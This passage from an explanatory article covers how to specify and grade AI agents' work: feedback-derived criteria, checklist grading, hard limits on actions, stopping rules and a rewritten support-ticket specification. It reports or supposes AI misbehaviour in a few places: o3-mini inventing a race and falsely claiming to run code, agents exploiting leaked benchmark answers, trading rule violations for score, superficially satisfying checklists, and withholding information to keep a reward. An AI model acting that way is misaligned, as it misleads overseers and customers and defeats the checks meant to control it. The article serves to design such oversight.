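The best sets usually needed six to ten criteria. Their coverage ranged from 60% on a benchmark of social conversations to 88% on two web benchmarks, and fell only slightly on feedback that the models hadn't used. Writing the feedback took less than five minutes per trajectory. Zhu and colleagues also used the criteria to improve an agent's performance in a puzzle game by more than 20%, with 18 annotated trajectories in each of three rounds.

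However, five of the researchers wrote the feedback for all but one of the environments, so most of these results don't show what ordinary users would care about. Feedback is also limited to what people notice, and reducing redundancy could make this worse by discarding a criterion that matters but that nobody has mentioned.

### Grading how the agent worked

Even when nobody can predict the answer, the company may know some steps that a careful agent should take. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist of such steps for each task. A model judge reads the agent's whole record and answers yes or no to each item. The compliance score is the percentage of yes answers, and a weighted version counts risky omissions more heavily.

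A test of this approach used 20 research questions with 133 checklist items in total. One question asked for the total points scored by Formula 1 drivers over 28 in a particular race. GPT-4.1 answered correctly but added up the points itself instead of using the required tool, so its weighted score was 84. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 because it followed the procedure almost perfectly, even though a reasoning error led it to the wrong answer. The o3-mini agent, which invented the race and falsely reported running code, scored 25.

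Grading by checklist and grading by final answer can therefore disagree in either direction. On 15 questions from GAIA, a public benchmark, o3-mini got one more answer right than GPT-4.1-mini, although its weighted compliance was 44 and GPT-4.1-mini's was 70. Some GAIA answers have leaked onto the web, so agents can sometimes find them without doing the research. The models are old and the sample is tiny, but a checklist can reveal this kind of shortcut, which can't be detected from the final answer alone.

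The judge agreed with human labels on at least 94% of the items, but it had to read records of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and it needs access to everything the agent did.

Writing a checklist also requires already knowing a good method. An agent that discovers a better one could fail the checklist, which is a serious drawback for open-ended tasks. For these tasks, the checklist should contain only steps that any acceptable method needs, such as recording where a figure came from. Even then, an agent could open the payment records to satisfy the checklist and ignore what they contain.

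### Limits on what the agent may do

If a prohibition is just a penalty within the score, the agent can still gain by violating it. Suppose a closed ticket earns one point and an unauthorised refund loses five. If one such refund lets the agent close six more tickets, it gains one point overall. A payment system that rejects unauthorised refunds makes this trade impossible.

Gritta and colleagues include a check that an agent used only approved websites. Such a check detects a violation after it has happened, while a block in the software can prevent it. But a block works only if it is implemented correctly, as the failed isolation in the Hugging Face incident showed. Limits also prevent some useful actions that nobody foresaw, such as a legitimate refund larger than the agent may issue.

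### When to stop, and who may change the rules

An agent that decides when to stop may stop too early or too late. REVOIR's reasoning suggests a general rule that the agent should continue while the expected improvement is worth more than the time and money the next step would take. But this relies on the agent's own estimate of the improvement, so the company also needs to set a limit on time or spending that the agent can't extend.

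Who ends the work also affects how the agent should do it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared conversations that ended with the agent's answer with ones in which the user could accept or correct it. With a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user had the last word, while the other methods needed more. A fixed period of commitment with regular reviews, as in the Station, addresses the risk that an agent gives up too early.

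When the outcome is uncertain, the success criterion may need to change. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* notes that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate it once they know more. It also warns that an agent that expects its reward to change may withhold information to keep the current one. The people who decide on the criterion should therefore use evidence that does not come through the agent. If they see only the agent's reports, they have little real control over the criterion, even if they have the right to change it.

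When an improved agent starts to show new faults, Zhu and colleagues instruct the model that writes the criteria to leave existing definitions unchanged and only add examples or new criteria, much as programmers keep old tests when they add features. This keeps earlier and later results comparable and stops anyone from making an old criterion easier. However, it also preserves faulty criteria, which can survive for a long time, as the broken tests in SWE-bench did. Someone needs the authority to withdraw a bad criterion, preferably while reporting results under both the old and new rules, as Park and Choi did when they changed their main measure.

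### The support ticket, rewritten

The company's original criterion was to close as many tickets as possible. A fuller specification, with example amounts and times, could read as follows.

| Line of the specification | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the customer's problem within company policy. Closed tickets earn no reward. | Quick replies that close the ticket and leave the problem | The company loses a cheap, immediate score |
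| Before replying about a charge, check the payment records and save what they show. | Confident answers that nobody has checked | Extra time on easy tickets, and no protection against complaints of a new kind |
| Ask the customer if her answer could change an action that is hard to undo. Otherwise act and invite a correction. | Irreversible mistakes and needless questions | Some of the customer's time, and some wrong first attempts |
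| The payment system blocks refunds above $50 unless a person approves them. | Large losses that the agent might accept for a better score | Delays for customers with large, legitimate claims |
| Close a ticket only when the records show that the fix has gone through. After three failed attempts or 30 minutes of work, pass it to a person. | False claims of success and endless attempts | More open tickets and more work for staff |
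| If the policy doesn't cover a case, ask the supervisor, who records her decision for later cases. | Literal readings of an incomplete policy | The supervisor's time, and decisions that may conflict |
| A week later, staff contact a random sample of customers from all assigned tickets. The agent can't see or edit the sample. | Counting customers who gave up as satisfied, and avoiding difficult tickets | Slow results, staff time and customers who don't reply |
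| Each month, staff turn complaints and sampled conversations into new checks. | Repeated faults that the first version left out | Reading time, and a bias towards what people notice |
| Only the support manager may change these lines, at the monthly review. Old measures run alongside new ones for a month. She may suspend the agent at any time. | Changes that make poor work look successful | Known faults may last until the next review |

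The random sample is the closest the company can get to observing the outcome. It replaces the count of customers who write again, because that count misses customers who give up. The sample is too slow and too small to grade every reply, so the company would use it to compare versions of the agent. Meanwhile, the checks on records and refunds would have to protect individual customers.

For the customer with the double charge, the agent would have to check the payment records before replying. It could refund a $40 charge itself but would need approval to refund a $400 one. In either case, the ticket would stay open until the refund had gone through.

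The request to "make our support better" would need a different first line, because nobody could check whether the agent had met it. The company could instead ask a question, such as why customers write twice about the same charge, and keep the limits on refunds and time and the rule about changes. The agent could then test its explanations against the records, but the manager would still have to decide whether the answer was useful.
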